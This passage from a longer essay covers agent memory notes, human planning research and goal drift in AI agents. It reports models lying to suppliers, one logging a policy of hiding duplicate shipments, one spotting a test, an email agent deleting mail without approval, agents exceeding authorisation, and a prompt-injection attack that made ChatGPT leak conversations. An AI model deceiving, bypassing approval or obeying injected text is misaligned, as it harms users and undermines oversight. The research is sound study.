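A low score can have other causes too. The Chinese outlet 新智元 reported in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 came 12th. The model recognised the test, remembered details from the original paper and suspected that ordinary setbacks were traps. It also placed orders too small to earn wholesale prices. Dishonesty can also partly explain a high score. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that all three models lied to suppliers, although GPT-6 Astra never did.

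The company has since begun *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which agents run real businesses they thought up themselves. Early results include a loss of $503 on a service that prints funeral programmes.

### How notes go wrong

A false entry can remain in an agent's context after the observation that caused it is gone. In one Vending-Bench run, Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its stock once, before a delivery arrived, and concluded that the supplier had cheated it. It then emailed the supplier every day, with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second, and by message 1,460 of 2,000 it was complaining of 77 days of fees. Haiku's context window filled after about 32 days on average, so the original check had probably dropped out long before, but its recent emails containing the accusation were still in the window.

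The same thing can happen with a feature list. If an agent marks a broken feature as passing, agents in later sessions have no reason to check it again. Anthropic found that apps built with its earlier harnesses often looked impressive but had real bugs when people used them, which is one reason it later added a separate agent to test the work. Ontario's hospitals may have had a similar problem with their surgical checklists.

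Notes can also turn a bad decision into a routine. Grok 4.7 recorded in its notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments, so it no longer had to decide each time whether to be honest about them.

Stale notes are harder to spot because they were once correct. Suppose an agent records that a supplier charges $1.10 for a can of cola, and a month later records a rise to $1.40. A vector search for the price of cola will find both notes and may rank the older one higher. In the experiment on competing statements, conflicting values like these sharply raised the models' error. *The Architecture of Forgetting*, from the newsletter Context Horizon, argues that agents with lasting memory forget too little, and that a small context window at least forced some choice about what to keep. This seems right for prices and delivery dates, but wrong for an instruction that should hold throughout a project.

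Repeated summaries put such instructions at risk. If each compaction has a 98 per cent chance of keeping a particular instruction, and the chances are independent, the instruction has about a 67 per cent chance (0.98^20) of surviving 20 compactions. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, described an agent losing an instruction in a single compaction. Yue had told the agent to suggest which emails to delete but to wait for approval before acting. The inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, the summary left out the instruction, and the agent began deleting emails. A harness can avoid this by keeping standing instructions in a separate file and adding them unchanged to every prompt.

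Other people can also plant text in an agent's memory. An agent that reads emails and web pages may follow instructions hidden in them, and if it saves those instructions to its notes, they will affect later sessions even if it never sees the source again. In 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that a malicious website could plant an instruction in ChatGPT's long-term memory. The app then sent the user's later conversations to a server that Rehberger controlled, until OpenAI blocked that route. A paper notebook can't be attacked in this way unless someone gets hold of it.

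Designers have started to treat memory files more like shared company records. ZenML's *Context Engineering and Memory Management for Production Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Anthropic's newer memory systems keep past versions and control who may change what. People can then trace and undo a bad entry, but only if they notice it.

### A reader that remembers nothing else

Like people, AI agents can write down more than they could otherwise keep track of, and can fill pages that they never read again. A harness has one advantage over a notebook, which is that it can put a file in the model's prompt at the start of every session. The model needs no training to read text that is already there, whereas the 19-year-old with severe memory problems had to learn to use a notebook. The advantage disappears when the model has to search for a note, because it must first infer that a relevant note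 might exist.

People's notes can also be much shorter than an agent's. Trollope's diary recorded only page counts because he carried the plot of *Doctor Thorne* in his head. A model with the same diary could calculate how far behind schedule it was, but it would have no information about the characters unless it also reread the manuscript. Its notes have to contain whatever a newcomer would need, including the approaches abandoned in earlier sessions and the reasons for abandoning them.

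Someone whose calendar shows the wrong day for an appointment may vaguely remember that the clinic called to change it. A model has general knowledge from training but no such memory of the project, so it has to check its notes against the work. That is a good reason for it to run the app in each session before building anything, regardless of what the progress file records about the previous session.

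## Making plans and deciding when to stick to them

Trollope could tell from his diary that he was behind only because he had already decided how many pages to write each week and when to finish. He therefore didn't have to work out every morning whether to write and how much. Such a decision is a plan, and people can make one without writing it down. A plan helps them only if they start on it at the right moment and don't keep reconsidering it. It can harm them if they keep following it after it stops making sense.

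### What a plan does

Philosophers have often explained intentions as combinations of beliefs and desires. Someone who raises an arm to stop a taxi wants a taxi and believes that raising an arm will get one. The philosopher Michael Bratman argues in *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992) that this approach neglects intentions about the future, which shape how people think between making a decision and acting on it.

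Bratman gives the example of planning to fly home to San Francisco on a Sunday evening. The plan settles that he will go and roughly when, but not how he will get to the airport, so he has to work that out before he leaves. He could take the afternoon limousine, but he has also planned to meet an old friend that afternoon, so he rules it out without weighing its merits. That leaves a taxi and a bus, which he can compare on speed and cost.

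Most plans are partial and leave some details open. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) describes someone who decides to buy a book on the way back from a lecture without yet choosing a route or a means of payment. Leaving these details open saves work, since circumstances may change before she has to choose. It also avoids needless conflicts between plans. If she plans to spend all her cash at lunch, she can't also plan to pay cash for the book, but she can still plan to buy it, since she could use a card.

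Planning of this kind suits anyone with limited time to think. As Bratman and colleagues point out, the longer an agent deliberates, the more likely the world is to change in ways that undermine its reasoning. Suppose a woman has five decisions to make about her day, with four options for each. If she compares every possible day, she has to consider 4^5 = 1,024 combinations. If she settles one decision at a time and leaves it settled, she considers at most 4 × 5 = 20 options, and fewer if her earlier choices rule some out. She may miss the best possible day, but she spends less time planning.

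A person who plans saves effort only if she treats her earlier decisions as settled. Other people also rely on her doing so. Bratman notes that people are more willing to arrange lunch with someone who rarely changes plans. Likewise, someone starting a book can more easily justify the early sacrifices if they know they won't abandon it at the first excuse.

### Sticking to a plan against present reasons

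The philosopher Donald Davidson compared an intention to "an interim report", a judgement based on what the person knows at the time. He saw no general reason to act on the intention if the person turns out to have misjudged the situation. On this account, planning to do something is not in itself a reason to do it.

Bratman's answer starts with the effort of reconsidering a plan. Suppose a woman has chosen a play over a piano concert, and finds at the theatre that the tickets cost more than she expected. If she thought it through again, she might reasonably choose the concert. But she would have to check when it starts, work out how to get there and change her arrangements for later in the evening. If the concert would be only slightly better, switching isn't worth the effort, and it is reasonable for her to see the play.

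A person can't calculate every time whether reconsidering a plan is worth the effort, because finding out how much she would gain takes most of the work of reconsidering. Bratman thinks people rely on habits that determine which surprises make them stop and think. These habits are reasonable if they serve a person well enough in the long run, even though they will sometimes lead her to keep a plan she would have done better to drop.

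The philosopher J. J. C. Smart objected to rule utilitarianism, the view that people should follow whichever rules have the best consequences. If good consequences are the only reason for a rule against breaking promises, he argued, it is "superstitious rule-worship" to keep a promise when breaking it would clearly do more good. Keeping a plan out of habit seems just as irrational when one can see that dropping it would be better.

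Bratman replies that the habits apply only when the answer is not obvious. If a person can plainly see that she would gain by changing course, even after allowing for the trouble of reconsidering, she should reconsider, unless she has reason to distrust her own judgement. This seems right for the theatre tickets, but the exception matters for the woman who keeps postponing her retirement saving. One more indulgence may look obviously better to her every time. The exception applies only if she recognises that she is a poor judge at such moments, which is one reason people make resolutions.

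The philosopher Edward McClennen thinks people should stick to some plans even when dropping them would obviously be better. He uses a version of a puzzle by Gregory Kavka, in which a billionaire offers a million dollars to anyone who, at midnight, really intends to drink a toxin the following afternoon. The toxin makes people sick but does not kill them, and a machine checks whether the person is capable of going through with it. The money arrives in the morning, so by the afternoon there is nothing to gain from drinking. A person who foresees this can't sincerely form the intention and never gets the money. McClennen argues that they should adopt a policy of carrying out such plans, and then drink the toxin, because people with that policy end up rich. Bratman replies that by the afternoon drinking would obviously be silly, so a reasonable person would not do it.

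This case is awkward for Bratman's position, because people who reason as he recommends miss out on the million. But ordinary plans seldom bring a reward in advance for an action that will be pointless when the time comes.

Bratman also suggests that McClennen's approach may suit an artificial agent better than a person. A designer can build in whichever policy for reconsidering plans works best in the long run, without having to justify following it in each case. This view was sensible for the planning programs of 1992, but it is less clearly right for a language model, which can produce reasoning about whether its own plan still makes sense.

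People also abandon plans without reconsidering them. Someone who planned to go for a run may pour coffee and open the newspaper without ever weighing up the run again. In *Intention inertia and the plasticity of planning*, Makowski (2016) argues that Bratman's account of stability needs an additional norm for such cases. The runner also needs something to prompt the run at the right moment.

### Tying a plan to a cue

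An implementation intention is a plan of the form "if situation X arises, I will do Y". Parks-Stamm and Gollwitzer's *Goal Implementation* gives the example of a student who wants an A in introductory psychology. She might plan that when she goes to bed on Sunday night, she will set an early alarm so she can read the textbook before the lecture.

Naming a situation in advance seems to make people quicker to notice it. In an experiment by Aarts and colleagues, participants had to redeem a coupon while walking through a cafeteria to the exit. Those who had made an if-then plan were more likely to remember the coupon. They had also been faster at recognising words related to their cue in a test before the walk.

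Linking an action to a situation in advance also lets people start without deciding again. Brandstätter and colleagues asked people to keep a square on top of a moving circle with a mouse, and to press a key whenever a number appeared. Wieber and Gollwitzer, in *Overcoming Procrastination through Planning*, report that people who had planned to respond quickly to the number 3 did so faster than people who had only practised writing it down. Their tracking did not get worse, so the planned response apparently took very little extra attention.

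Planning produces something like a habit, but people can acquire it in one sitting, and it depends on the goal behind it. When experimenters told participants they no longer needed to reach the goal, the plan's effect disappeared.

Wieber and Gollwitzer suggest that someone who keeps putting off an essay could plan to work on it for 20 minutes as soon as they turn on the computer. This is a good plan because the writer is certain to encounter the cue and can't mistake it. The cue also comes just before they might otherwise start reading email, and the action is definite and small enough to begin at once. A plan to "make more time for the essay this week" has no cue and no clear first step. The runner could plan to put on running shoes straight after pouring the coffee, before touching the newspaper.

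Choosing a likely obstacle as the cue also helps. Parks-Stamm and Gollwitzer describe a study in which middle-aged women compared the healthy life they wanted with what stood in their way, and then made if-then plans for those obstacles. They ate better and exercised more than women who had only read about the benefits, and the improvement was still there four months later.

Someone who wants to break a habit should plan what to do in its place. In one experiment, people who planned to eat healthily ate more healthy food but just as much unhealthy food as before. Plans to recycle rubbish instead of throwing it away worked better, and the new habit was still in place two months later.

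### How well if-then plans work

Psychologists often report the benefit of a plan as an effect size,

d = (average with a plan − average with only a goal) / standard deviation

where the standard deviation measures how much people's results normally vary. In *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement* (2006), Gollwitzer and Sheeran combined 94 tests with more than 8,000 participants and found a d of 0.65. If results follow a bell curve, the average person with a plan does better than about 74 per cent of people who have only the goal.

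*The when and how of planning* (Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer, 2025) extended this to 642 tests. Effect sizes ranged from 0.27 to 0.66 across measures of thinking, feeling and behaviour. At the lower figure, the average planner does better than about 61 per cent of people who didn't plan. Plans worked better when they had an if-then form, and when people rehearsed them or were highly motivated to reach the goal. These comparisons are mostly between studies that also differed in other ways, so rehearsal, for example, may not have caused the whole difference.

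Some individual results are much larger. In a study of breast self-examination, 64 per cent of women who had planned when and where to do it did so, compared with 14 per cent of those who had not. But Milkman, Beshears and colleagues (2011), in *Using Implementation Intentions Prompts to Enhance Influenza Vaccination Rates*, point out that many earlier studies were small, lost many participants or relied on people's own reports of what they did. Some also involved a conversation with a researcher, which may have pressured people to follow through.

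Their own trial avoided these problems. It covered 3,272 employees of an American utility company who were at least 50 or had a health condition that made flu more dangerous. Every employee received a letter listing the times and places of free flu-shot clinics at work. Some letters also had a space to write a date to attend, and others had a space for a date and a time. Nobody collected what the employees wrote, and the clinics' records showed who had come.

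| Letter | Vaccinated at work | Gain after adjusting for differences between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic details only | 33.1% | – |
| Prompt to write a date | 35.6% | 1.5 points, could be chance |
| Prompt to write a date and time | 37.1% | 4.2 points, statistically significant |

The groups were not quite comparable, so the difference between them may not be due to adding the time. Employees whose workplace held a clinic on only one day could not be in the date-only group, and the date-and-time prompt helped most at those workplaces, by about 8 to 9 points. Where clinics ran on several days, its effect could have been due to chance. A prompt may therefore help mainly when people have a single opportunity and could easily miss it.

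By a standard conversion, a rise from 33.1 to 37.1 per cent is an effect size of only about d = 0.1. That is still a worthwhile gain from a few extra words in a letter the company was sending anyway. A prompt to write something down is a weaker treatment than forming a plan with a researcher, and some employees surely ignored the prompt.

A trial at a private gym in the American Midwest found no benefit from planning workouts. Economists paid 877 members $20 each to fill in a form. Half chose the days and times when they would exercise over the next two weeks, while the others recorded when they had exercised in the previous two. The planners then went to the gym 2.3 times on average and the others 2.6 times. After adjusting for differences between the groups, the economists could rule out an improvement of more than 2 per cent.

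The planners took the form seriously, since they were more than twice as likely to turn up on a day they had chosen as on any other day. But they planned about seven visits each, three times as many as they made. Their plans predicted when they would go but didn't make them go more often. After missing a Tuesday workout, people can tell themselves they will go on Wednesday, an option they don't have after missing the only flu clinic. The form asked only about times, so a plan that also dealt with tiredness or a late meeting might have worked better.

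### Smaller effects in larger trials

Planning prompts are a kind of nudge, a small change to how people encounter a choice that leaves their options and financial incentives essentially unchanged. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2020) compared nudge trials in academic journals with every eligible trial that two American "nudge units" ran for federal and local government.

| | Journal trials | Government trials |
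|---|---|---|
| Trials | 26 | 126 |
| People | about 505,000 | over 23 million |
| Median number of people receiving each nudge | 484 | 10,006 |
| Smallest effect a typical trial could reliably detect | 6.3 points | 0.8 points |
| Average effect | 8.7 points | 1.4 points |

A trial with 484 people in a group is usually too small to detect a gain of one or two percentage points. If the result is significant, the estimate is likely to be too high, and researchers are more likely to publish it. DellaVigna and Linos estimate that trials with no significant result had only about a one in ten chance of appearing in a journal. Allowing for this cuts the average effect in journals to about 3.2 points. The journal trials also used more face-to-face nudges than the government trials, which relied more on letters and emails.

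The government nudges typically combined planning prompts with simpler wording, reminders and comparisons with what other people do, so their results can't be used to measure how much a plan adds. The results still give a reason to suspect that the average of 0.65 for if-then plans is too high, since many of the studies behind it were small. But publication bias would have to be severe to explain the whole benefit across 642 tests, and the flu-shot trial, which didn't have the weaknesses of the earlier studies, also found a gain.

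### Bold and cautious agents

People who have started on a plan still have to decide when to reconsider it. Bratman and colleagues addressed this problem by designing an artificial agent with one component that discards options conflicting with its plans and another that identifies events important enough to reopen a plan anyway. If the second component reacts to too many events, the agent spends its time deliberating. If it reacts to too few, the agent keeps working towards things that are no longer there.

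David Kinny and Michael Georgeff explored this trade-off with simulations in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (1991). Their agent moved around a grid with obstacles, where holes appeared and later vanished. It scored points by reaching a hole before it vanished, and planning a route took some of that time. Kinny and Georgeff varied how fast the world changed relative to the agent and measured the share of the available points it collected.

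A bold agent carried out its whole plan before making another, while a cautious one reconsidered after every step. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious agents wasted time reconsidering plans that were still good. When the world changed quickly, cautious agents did better because they could respond when a hole vanished or a better one appeared.

The best policy also depends on how long planning takes. Suppose a hole is ten steps away, each step takes one unit of time and making a plan takes two. The bold agent plans once and arrives after 2 + 10 = 12 units. The cautious agent plans before every step and needs 10 × (2 + 1) = 30, by which time the hole may well have gone. If planning takes only 0.1 units, the bold agent needs 10.1 and the cautious agent 11. Caution then adds only 0.9 units to a successful trip. It can save about eight units if the hole vanishes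 after the second step, because the bold agent still walks the remaining eight steps.

Kinny and Georgeff also tried agents that kept to their plan unless a particular event occurred, such as the hole they were heading for disappearing. These did better than bold agents that carried on regardless. Checking whether a target still exists takes much less computation than replanning the whole route.

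The simulations leave out one of Bratman's main reasons for sticking to plans, which is that other people rely on what we will do next. Their results still fit everyday experience. A novelist can set a quota of 40 pages a week and leave it unchanged for months, while the manager of an emergency ward may have to revise the day's plan several times before lunch.

### When a plan gets in the way

If-then plans can make people miss other ways of reaching the same goal. Parks-Stamm and Gollwitzer describe an experiment they ran with Gabriele Oettingen, in which people listened to a story and typed the first letter of every five-letter word. Those who had made plans for "Laura" and "mouse" caught these two words more often than people without plans, but missed more of the other five-letter words. Similarly, someone who plans to order broccoli whenever it is on the menu may overlook the salads.

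People with a plan can also be slow to see that it is failing. Jaudas and colleagues asked participants to find the shortest way through a series of mazes, and told them that a green arrow would mark a shortcut. Some planned to press a button whenever the arrow appeared. The arrow was right only 30 per cent of the time, but these participants were more reluctant to give up on it than people who had only the goal. The difference disappeared when the experimenter told people explicitly that they were failing.

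Some of this rigidity comes from a sense of obligation. In a study by Häfner, participants had to fill in a questionnaire at the end of a session. Partway through, the computer appeared to crash, leaving them with a five-minute wait and the questionnaire beside the screen. Of those who had only the goal of completing it, 57 per cent filled it in during the wait, compared with 34 per cent of those who had planned to do it at the end. But 38 per cent of the participants thought the experimenter would not want them to fill it in early, and when they were excluded, the two groups did not differ.

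Planning seems to harm perfectionists who are driven by fear of other people's criticism. They made less progress after forming if-then plans, and planning was associated with negative feelings. Perfectionists trying to meet their own standards benefited from planning.

A plan can include a prompt to reconsider. Henderson and colleagues had people choose a strategy for a task and then gave them disappointing results. Some had planned to switch strategy if this happened, and they did so even when their results showed signs of improving. Others had planned to think about how the strategy was going, and they were more willing to keep it if their results were improving. A doctoral student could plan to review her thesis topic if two experiments in a row fail, instead of asking herself every Monday whether to give it up.

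## Plans and reminders against goal drift in AI agents

An AI agent can start work on one goal and gradually turn to another, like the person who plans a run and ends up reading the newspaper. Researchers call this goal drift. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a form of it in which a temporary subgoal crowds out the goal it was supposed to serve. For example, an agent that checks other agents' answers may reject good ones because it puts too much weight on keeping out doubtful ones.

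Engineers try to prevent drift by stating the goal more firmly, repeating it during the work, or having the agent keep a task list. All of these add text about the goal to the model's context window. But agents often drift while the goal is still there, so it isn't obvious that more text will help.

### A trading simulation

Drift is easiest to measure in a task where every action serves either the assigned goal or a rival one. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, built a simulation in which an agent manages the investments of a fictional firm called Apex Capital. Its system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of its context, gives it a goal such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in. In each step, which represents one quarter, the agent sees new prices and buys or sells stocks. Each stock serves either the emissions goal or profit,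 but not both.

Messages then push the agent towards the other goal, though none tells it to change its goal. An agent with the emissions goal might read that rival funds are doing better, or get an email from a pension trustee complaining about returns. Other messages distract it with technical questions, and once it has drifted, news articles praise its new strategy. The most effective messages appealed to values that models learn in training, for instance by arguing that higher profits would help pension funds.

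The main score is

drift = (share of budget spent on the goal without pressure) − (share spent on the goal under pressure)

An agent that spends 80 per cent of its budget on the right stocks when left alone, and 60 per cent under pressure, has a drift score of 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. The score can't go below 0 or above 1. A second score measures drift through inaction, which means failing to sell stocks bought for an earlier goal.

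Arike and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, with 20 runs in each condition. When the system prompt simply stated the goal, all four drifted. Drift scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to minimise emissions and from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to maximise profits. The two more capable models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted most with the profit goal, scoring above 0.9.

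Adding two sentences to the system prompt nearly eliminated this drift. The agent now had instructions to treat profit as its only goal, spend its whole budget on pursuing it, and ignore emissions completely. These instructions stated the goal more firmly and also ruled out compromise. A human fund manager told only to "maximise profits" might reasonably give some weight to a complaint about polluted groundwater, so some of the drift under the shorter prompt was probably a fair reading of a vague instruction.

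The firmer wording was not enough in a harder version of the task, where the agent first had to pursue profit as a step towards the emissions goal, then switch back once the fund reached a certain size. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a profit phase of only 16 quarters. In 240 runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks after the switch, even when the profit phase lasted 64 quarters and filled more than 90,000 tokens, but it was occasionally slow to sell those it already held. The other models also did worse at selling than at buying.

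### Copying what the transcript shows

Agents may drift because the goal statement loses influence as more text separates it from the current step. Arike and colleagues tested this by replacing the profit phase with a single token repeated to the same length. Drift was mostly much lower, so distance alone could not explain the original drift.

They then kept the messages to the agent but replaced its own earlier replies and trades with random strings. The more random text the context contained, the worse the agents did afterwards. Agents therefore seem to copy the pattern of their own past behaviour. After 32 quarters of buying for profit, an agent's context contains 32 examples of doing so and one instruction to stop. The evidence for this is only suggestive, since most correlations were not statistically significant.

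If agents copy what is in the transcript, a good agent should get worse when it takes over from a bad one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did drift when it continued transcripts from GPT-4o mini. Menon, Saebo and colleagues tested this with newer models in *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026). They scored drift as the share of money in the wrong stocks once the agent had invested everything, so an agent could return to a score of zero by correcting its course.

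With the profit goal and 30 quarters of pressure, GPT-4o mini drifted, but the newer models stayed at or very near zero. Menon and colleagues then gave the newer models the transcript of a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted, and had them continue for ten quarters with the goal still in the system prompt:

- Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash took up the drift and generally made it worse.
- Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with step-by-step reasoning switched on, usually identified the right goal but struggled to act on it.
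- GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal.

When the transcript included a 32-quarter phase with a different goal, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift within ten quarters. Most of the other models put new money into stocks that fit their current goal but kept inherited stocks that didn't.

The drift that these models inherited under pressure came from a single GPT-4o mini transcript, so a different transcript might have had more or less effect. The setting also matters. In a second simulation, the agent decided the order in which emergency room patients were treated. It had to put insured patients first, while messages urged it to treat the sickest first. After taking over from GPT-4o mini under this pressure, only Qwen3-235B still showed notable drift. The score measures faithfulness to the assigned goal, not whether that goal is good, and many people would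 prefer the agent that drifted in this case.

Inherited drift could be a problem for a harness that gives routine work to a cheap model and later switches to a stronger one. If the stronger model drifts because it copies bad examples in the transcript, starting it with a handoff file instead should help by removing most of them, though neither study tested this.

More recent models still drift in some settings. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) analysed 600 runs in which agents exceeded their authorisation, 200 of them from Claude Sonnet 4.6. Its final task set favours cases where agents had already drifted in repeated trials, so these numbers don't show how common the problem is. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) found drift in more realistic programming work. The likely causes it names are pressure, accumulated context, and how well the instruction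 fits the values a model learned in training.

### Whether drift levels off

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Drift No More?* that drift settles at a steady level, which reminders can lower, rather than continuing to grow as each lapse makes the next more likely. They compared a model's probabilities for each next token with those of GPT-4.1, which they treated as a model that keeps to the goal. They measured the difference using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities match and grows as they move apart.

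Their general equation is

D(next turn) = D + g(D) + noise − effect of any reminder

where g(D) is the systematic change from one turn to the next. They estimated this change with a straight line, a + bD. The change is zero when D = −a/b, and they call this value the equilibrium.

In one task, models rewrote a passage for eight turns under fixed rules, such as using exactly three bullet points and an academic tone, while new requests pulled them towards a chattier style. For LLaMA-3.1-8B, a small open model, a was 29.2 and b was −1.432, which puts the equilibrium at 29.2/1.432, or about 20.4. Ignoring noise, a conversation that started at a divergence of 10 would go as follows:

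| Turn | D | Change by the next turn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | +14.9 |
| 2 | 24.9 | −6.4 |
| 3 | 18.5 | +2.8 |
| 4 | 21.2 | −1.2 |
| 5 | 20.0 | +0.5 |

The divergence overshoots and then closes in on 20.4, because each turn multiplies its distance from that level by 1 + b, or −0.432.

With reminders, the estimates for the same model were a = 42.9 and b = −2.444, and Dongre and colleagues report that the equilibrium fell to 17.6. But 1 + b is now −1.444, so each turn moves the conversation further from 17.6, and the equation doesn't settle there. A conversation that began 1 unit away would be 1.4 units away on the next turn, then 2.1, then 3.0. For the larger LLaMA-3.1-70B, the estimated equilibrium rose with reminders, from 14.8 to 15.7.

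The negative values of b are also only weak evidence that anything pulls a model back towards its goal. If D varied at random around a fixed average, an unusually high value would tend to be followed by a lower one, and b would be near −1. The data suggest that drift didn't build up quickly in these conversations, but eight turns can't show what happens over hundreds.

Their direct measurements support reminders more strongly. In simulated customer service, the tested models played customers with a fixed aim, such as exchanging a keyboard. Restating the aim at turns 4 and 7 cut the average divergence by 6 to 12 per cent across three models. It also raised another model's average rating of how well the customers' replies fitted their aims, from about 2.8 to 3.4 out of 5.

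### Task lists that keep the goal in recent text

An agent can also write its own reminders. *Context Engineering for AI Agents* (Ji, 2025) describes how Manus, a general-purpose agent, creates a to-do file for complex tasks and rewrites it as it completes items. A typical task takes about 50 tool calls, which leaves the original request far back in the context. Each rewrite puts the plan at the end of the context, where Ji expects it to have more influence on the next step.

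Ji gives no measurements, but Fan, Zhang and colleagues ran a controlled test of a similar method in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026). Their harness prompted the model to write and update a plan, and showed it the latest version before every turn. They tested the harness with and without the plan on 500 real software problems.

| Model | Solved without plan | Solved with plan | Cost per task without plan | Cost per task with plan |
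|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 13.6% | 25.2% | $0.02 | $0.09 |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 46.6% | 44.0% | $0.25 | $0.34 |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 67.8% | 65.8% | $3.31 | $2.33 |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5 | 69.0% | 68.6% | $4.65 | $3.14 |

Only the weakest model solved significantly more problems with a plan. The plan extended its typical run from five turns to 40 and reduced the share of runs that ended before it had changed any code from 69 to 28 per cent. The two strongest models already kept going long enough without a plan. For them, the plan mainly prevented repeated checks of finished work, which cut costs by about 30 per cent.

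This is good evidence that a visible plan affects when an agent stops, but we can learn little from it about drift. Fan and colleagues measured solved problems, and nothing in the tasks pushed the agent towards a rival goal. They also switched the planning instructions and the repeated display of the plan on and off together, so the benefit may have come from making a plan rather than from seeing it every turn.

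Another approach is to remind the agent only when it seems to need a reminder. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Remember When It Matters*, ran a second agent that kept notes on the first one's work and decided at intervals whether to send a reminder. This raised success rates by 8.3 percentage points on command-line tasks and by 6.8 points on customer-service tasks. The reminders could include facts and earlier failed attempts as well as goals, so some of the gain may come from better information.

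A to-do list is also a poor place for prohibitions, because they are never finished and can't be ticked off. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents increasingly broke instructions not to do something as a conversation grew, but kept following instructions to include something. An agent that adds a required phrase to every reply can copy its recent replies, while one that avoids bullet points leaves no visible example of the rule to copy. The paper attributes most of the decline to dilution, meaning that the rule becomes a smaller share of the text as the conversation grows. By turn 25, a rule from turn 2 is followed by 23 turns of other text.

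This seems to conflict with Arike and colleagues' finding that distance hardly matters, but their filler was one token repeated thousands of times, which gives a model nothing else to act on. Real conversation contains other things a model can act on, and in the earlier experiment on competing statements, a single rival value greatly increased the models' error.

### Forgetting a commitment and failing to apply it

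*The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (Arjmandi, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of drift in AI agents. In commitment drift, the intention is missing from the agent's later context. In binding drift, it is still there, but the agent fails to connect it with the right object. People make similar mistakes when they miss a dose of medicine. They may forget to take it, which an alarm helps prevent, or they may remember but open the wrong bottle, which a clear label helps prevent.

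Arjmandi tested this with an agent that plays puzzle games while ordinary software stores its plan. Without the stored plan, the agent's goal-abandonment score rose from 0.00 to 1.00, the maximum, while binding errors stayed at zero.

The distinction is useful, but the experiment is very weak evidence for it. It used one game with three runs per condition, and only two of the three runs without a stored plan produced a score. The agent never completed a level in any condition. The score also compares the agent's moves with the plan the full system would have made. The software works out that plan in the background without showing it to the model, so the agent will naturally fail to follow it. Binding errors could hardly occur, since ordinary code handled the aiming.

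Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, reports a more careful experiment on a simpler task. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, processed 400 records one at a time. For each record, it had to write a running count, copy a code and add two numbers. If the code had appeared in an earlier record, the model had to mark the new one as a duplicate instead of adding the numbers.

The model never lost count in 8,000 steps, but it sometimes failed to apply the rule about duplicates. In the second half of the runs on one machine, it missed 4 of 100 repeats when the original was 5 or 40 records back, and 20 of 80 when the original was 150 records back. It also began to mark new codes as duplicates.

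Serval then disrupted the count by inserting a block of irrelevant text before every record, and tried several remedies over 200 steps:

| Added after the irrelevant text | Runs with a counting error |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 15 of 20 |
| Neutral text as long as the reminder | 19 of 20 |
| The correct last count, before every record from the second on | 0 of 20 |

A single reminder after the first mistake was much less reliable. Of the 15 runs that received one, four recovered and stayed correct to the end, four recovered but later went wrong again, and five never recovered. The other two either slipped again within five steps or ended too soon to judge.

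The content of a reminder also mattered. When Serval repeated the full rules before every record, the model made a mistake about duplicates within 25 steps in every run, though there were only a dozen. Repeating instructions can therefore do harm, at least in a small model.

These results are strong for this model and task, but Serval points out that the experiment doesn't measure goals. The model only had to carry a number forward, and nothing in the task encouraged it to do anything else. The reminder was also always correct because the experimenter's software supplied it. An agent's harness can easily repeat the user's original request, but it may not have an equally reliable record of the agent's progress.

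### When the reminder is the only statement of the goal

The Portuguese students whose alarms went off at 7 p.m. had already agreed to send an email, and the alarm reminded them to do it. Some people with head injuries kept up their routines for weeks after returning their pagers. A model can't form a routine this way during a run, because its weights stay fixed. If a reminder keeps working after the harness stops repeating it, the effect has to come from text still in the context. This is probably what happened in Serval's four lasting recoveries, where each correct count gave the model a correct number to continue from.

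The drift experiments show that stating a goal is often not enough to keep an agent pursuing it, because the agents drifted while the system prompt still stated the goal. They don't show that a model has no goal apart from the text that states it. In another test by Menon and colleagues, agents pursued profit for 15 quarters, and then the system prompt changed to the emissions goal without any announcement. Although no instruction in their context now told them to pursue profit, Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently kept doing so, influenced more by their own past trades than by the stated goal.

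None of these studies removed the entire goal statement while keeping the rest of the transcript. In that situation, an agent might infer the goal from its earlier work or fall back on habits from training. The closest real case is Summer Yue's email agent, which lost the instruction to wait for approval when its harness summarised the conversation. A person who forgot that instruction might have remembered it after seeing the first email disappear, but the agent had no other record of it.

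Who writes the reminder also matters. At the end of the hardest trading runs, Arike and colleagues asked each agent what its goal was. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never named a wrong goal, but GPT-4o mini did in a large majority of runs. If an agent with the wrong goal rewrote its own to-do list, it would probably copy that goal into the list and then read it back at every step. This is another reason for the harness to repeat the user's original wording.

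## Commitment devices: restricting or penalising one's later choices

In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses has to sail past the Sirens, whose singing lures sailors to their deaths. On the goddess Circe's advice, he plugs his crew's ears with wax and has them tie him to the mast, so that he can hear the song but can't go to it. He tells them to tie him tighter if he begs to be released.

A commitment device is an arrangement a person makes now to remove or penalise some of their own later choices. Ulysses needs one because he expects to want something different once he hears the song, and a note or an alarm would not help him then. The woman who keeps postponing her retirement saving has the same problem.

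### Why someone would pay to lose an option

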